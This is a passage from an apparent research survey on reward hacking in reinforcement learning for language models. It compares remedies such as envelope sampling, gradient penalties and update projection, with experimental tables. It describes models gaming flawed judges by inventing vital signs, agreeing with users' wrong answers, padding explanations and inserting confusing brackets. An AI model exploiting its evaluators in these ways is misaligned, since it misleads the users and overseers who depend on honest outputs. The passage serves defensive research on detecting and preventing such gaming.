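where π_f is the policy that results from optimising reward f. In practice, the developer first trains a policy on the uncorrected judge, then samples from that policy with extra weight on its rarer outputs. The developer thus lets the model find the judge's mistakes before paying experts to correct them.

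They prove that this choice gives the best worst-case coverage of the policies under consideration. The remaining loss, compared with training on the true reward under the same KL penalty, is at most

(β/2) × C × Var(r − h),

where C measures how badly the sample can underrepresent an output, and Var(r − h) is the variance, over the sampled outputs, of the difference between the corrected judge r and the true reward h.

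In one experiment, Qwen3-4B wrote clinical notes from conversations between doctors and patients, and a larger model judged their completeness. A much stronger model, GPT-5.6 Terra, supplied the true score. The judge rewarded notes for including vital signs such as blood pressure, even when Qwen3-4B had invented them. The researchers revised the judge's instructions using only eight scored notes.

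| | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | True quality |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.6% | 0.651 |
| Judge corrected with notes from the base policy | 19.8% | 0.563 |
| Judge corrected with envelope samples | 1.0% | 0.658 |

Both corrections used the same number of notes, so the difference comes from which notes they covered. Envelope sampling prevented the harm but barely improved quality over the untrained model.

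In a second task, a model chose between the correct answer to a trivia question and a wrong answer that the user believed. The judge rewarded agreement with the user, and optimising against this judge raised the error rate from 3.1% to 37.7%. After 256 labels on envelope samples, the error rate was 2.1%, compared with more than 33% after the same number of labels on base-policy answers. The researchers computed the optimised policies exactly instead of training them, so this result isolates the effect of the labels but does not test ordinary training.

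Li and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by repairing their verifier in two ways. One repair removed a wrong answer that the verifier accepted on every problem. The other removed the same number of errors, but with different wrong answers on different problems. After training, true accuracy was 8 points higher with the first repair at one learning rate and 38 points higher at a larger one. The verifier's reward stayed above 97% in both cases, so it would not have revealed the difference.

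Some errors do little damage wherever they occur. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues trained a model to explain why a program allowed or blocked an action, a task where they could compute exactly which reasons mattered. One faulty verifier ignored irrelevant reasons, so the model padded its explanations with them. The proxy score reached 0.940 while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. With a verifier that confused closely related reasons, the true score rose above 0.8.

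Before training, Arunkumar and colleagues measured how often each verifier preferred the worse of two explanations. The verifier that ignored padding did so 21% of the time, and the one that confused related reasons did so 3% of the time. A verifier that checked only the final decision was no better than chance at choosing the better explanation, yet training against it lowered the true score only to 0.714. It gave nearly every output full marks, so 137 of the 150 training steps had no effect. This agrees with the covariance identity, since a proxy that gives every output the same score has zero covariance with the true reward.

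### Penalising large gradients

Some remedies leave the proxy alone and change the updates instead. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that hacks tend to be sharp peaks in the proxy. Suppose a judge gives an answer 1 point out of 5, but gives 5 to the same answer with some extra brackets. If true quality changes only gradually between similar answers, the judge must be wrong about at least one of them. They therefore maximise

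expected proxy reward − γ‖∇J‖²,

where ∇J is the gradient of the expected proxy reward and γ sets the strength of the penalty. This steers training towards flat regions, where small changes to the parameters have little effect on the proxy. To estimate the penalty's effect cheaply, they compare the gradient at the current parameters with the gradient a short step away.

The table shows accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, after training with a small language model as the judge.

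| Method | 0.5-billion-parameter model | 1.5-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No penalty | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient penalty | 41.0% | 67.8% |

Without a penalty, the smaller model learned to output brackets and formatting tags that confused the judge. Its accuracy peaked early and then fell, and the gradient grew larger as this hacking began.

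Ackermann and colleagues also tested whether staying near the base policy is what makes a KL penalty work. They periodically reset the penalty's reference point to the current policy, which let the model keep moving away from its start. On a summarisation task, this raised one model's win rate from 62.2% to 78.1%. In theory, repeated resets lead to the same policy as a weaker penalty, but no weaker penalty did as well in practice. This suggests that the path training takes matters as well as the distance it covers. However, resets made no real difference for one of the four models they tested.

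Their theoretical argument assumes continuous actions, and they acknowledge that it does not rule out flat regions where the proxy is wrong. Tampering with a test might fall in such a region, because it earns the full reward no matter how the rest of the answer is written. A gradient penalty would then do little to discourage it.

### Projecting updates onto trusted directions

In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026), Deng, Huang and colleagues restricted the direction of updates instead of their size. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on math problems whose prompts contained a loophole and measured the true reward on problems without it.

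They first looked for a sign of hacking in the parameters. For each weight matrix, they used singular value decomposition, which breaks a matrix into directions ordered by size, to find the largest direction in the total change since the start of training. They then compared this direction at steps 20 and 80, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. The similarity averaged about 0.8 in a clean run and roughly 0.2 lower in a run that hacked. In the layers that changed most, it sometimes fell below 0.1.

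Their remedy begins with a short period of supervised training on clean data. The largest directions of change in that period become the trusted ones. During reinforcement learning, each gradient G is replaced by

U Λ Uᵀ G,

where the columns of U are the trusted directions and Λ gives more weight to the larger ones. The update loses any component outside these directions. The table shows the true reward with 1, 5 or 10 trusted directions. The third row is sharpness-aware minimisation, another method that favours flat regions.

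| Method | Peak | After one epoch | After two epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 0.505 | 0.190 | 0.00 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.509 | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| Sharpness-aware minimisation | 0.525 | 0.44 | 0.00 |
| Projection, 1 direction | 0.522 | 0.516 | 0.514 |
| Projection, 5 directions | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |
| Projection, 10 directions | 0.541 | 0.532 | 0.510 |

Every run included a small KL penalty, which did not prevent the collapse on its own. The two methods that favour flat regions only delayed it. After one epoch they might have seemed to partly work, but after two the true reward was zero.

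Projection may also just delay hacking. With 5 or 10 directions, the models avoided hacking for about 200 steps, and two epochs took about 190 steps, judging by the batch settings. After 400 steps with one direction, the proxy had not reached the level typical of hacking, but such a tight restriction also limits what the model can learn.

Deng, Huang and colleagues call the work preliminary, and it covers one model and one kind of loophole. The change in direction may be a result of hacking rather than its cause, since a model that starts learning a different behaviour will probably change different parameters. The success of projection is better evidence that direction matters, but a comparison with randomly chosen directions would help show whether the clean data matters or whether any tight restriction would slow hacking.

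### Which remedies need the true objective

Moya and colleagues extend their argument about training logs from monitoring to remedies. They prove that no method using only those logs can guarantee fewer accepted errors without also losing correct answers, because the logs do not show which answer is correct when a verifier accepts two and only one is right. The proof also covers penalties that depend only on the policy and the verifier.

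Such penalties can still work when the assumptions behind them are right. A KL penalty needs a base policy that seldom hacks, an ensemble needs members that make different mistakes, and a gradient penalty needs hacks to be sharp peaks. The other remedies require some information about the true objective.

| Remedy | Information needed about the true objective | Effect on the decline |
|---|---|---|
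| Karwowski and colleagues' stopping rule | A limit on the angle between the rewards | Prevented in small environments, with some reward lost |
| KL penalty | None, except to choose its weight well | Often acts like stopping early |
| Chi-squared penalty on visits | The correlation under the base policy | Final reward stayed above the base policy's |
| Ensemble | None beyond the original preference labels | Not seen in best-of-n sampling; only reduced in reinforcement learning |
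| Envelope sampling | True scores for selected outputs | Largely prevented in two tasks |
| Gradient penalty | None, except to choose its weight well | Much reduced with a language-model judge; only delayed with a loophole |
| Projection | Clean training examples | Prevented for two epochs, possibly only delayed |

The penalties and data filter in Countdown-Code also belong with the remedies that need such information, because someone has to recognise the shortcut first.

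Moya and colleagues propose correcting the updates with audits, in which someone checks whether accepted answers are correct. The correction makes hacks less likely and correct answers more likely if it is strong enough to outweigh the verifier's pull towards hacks. In their language-model experiment, correctness fell under ordinary training and rose with the correction, even though they audited only some of the answers.
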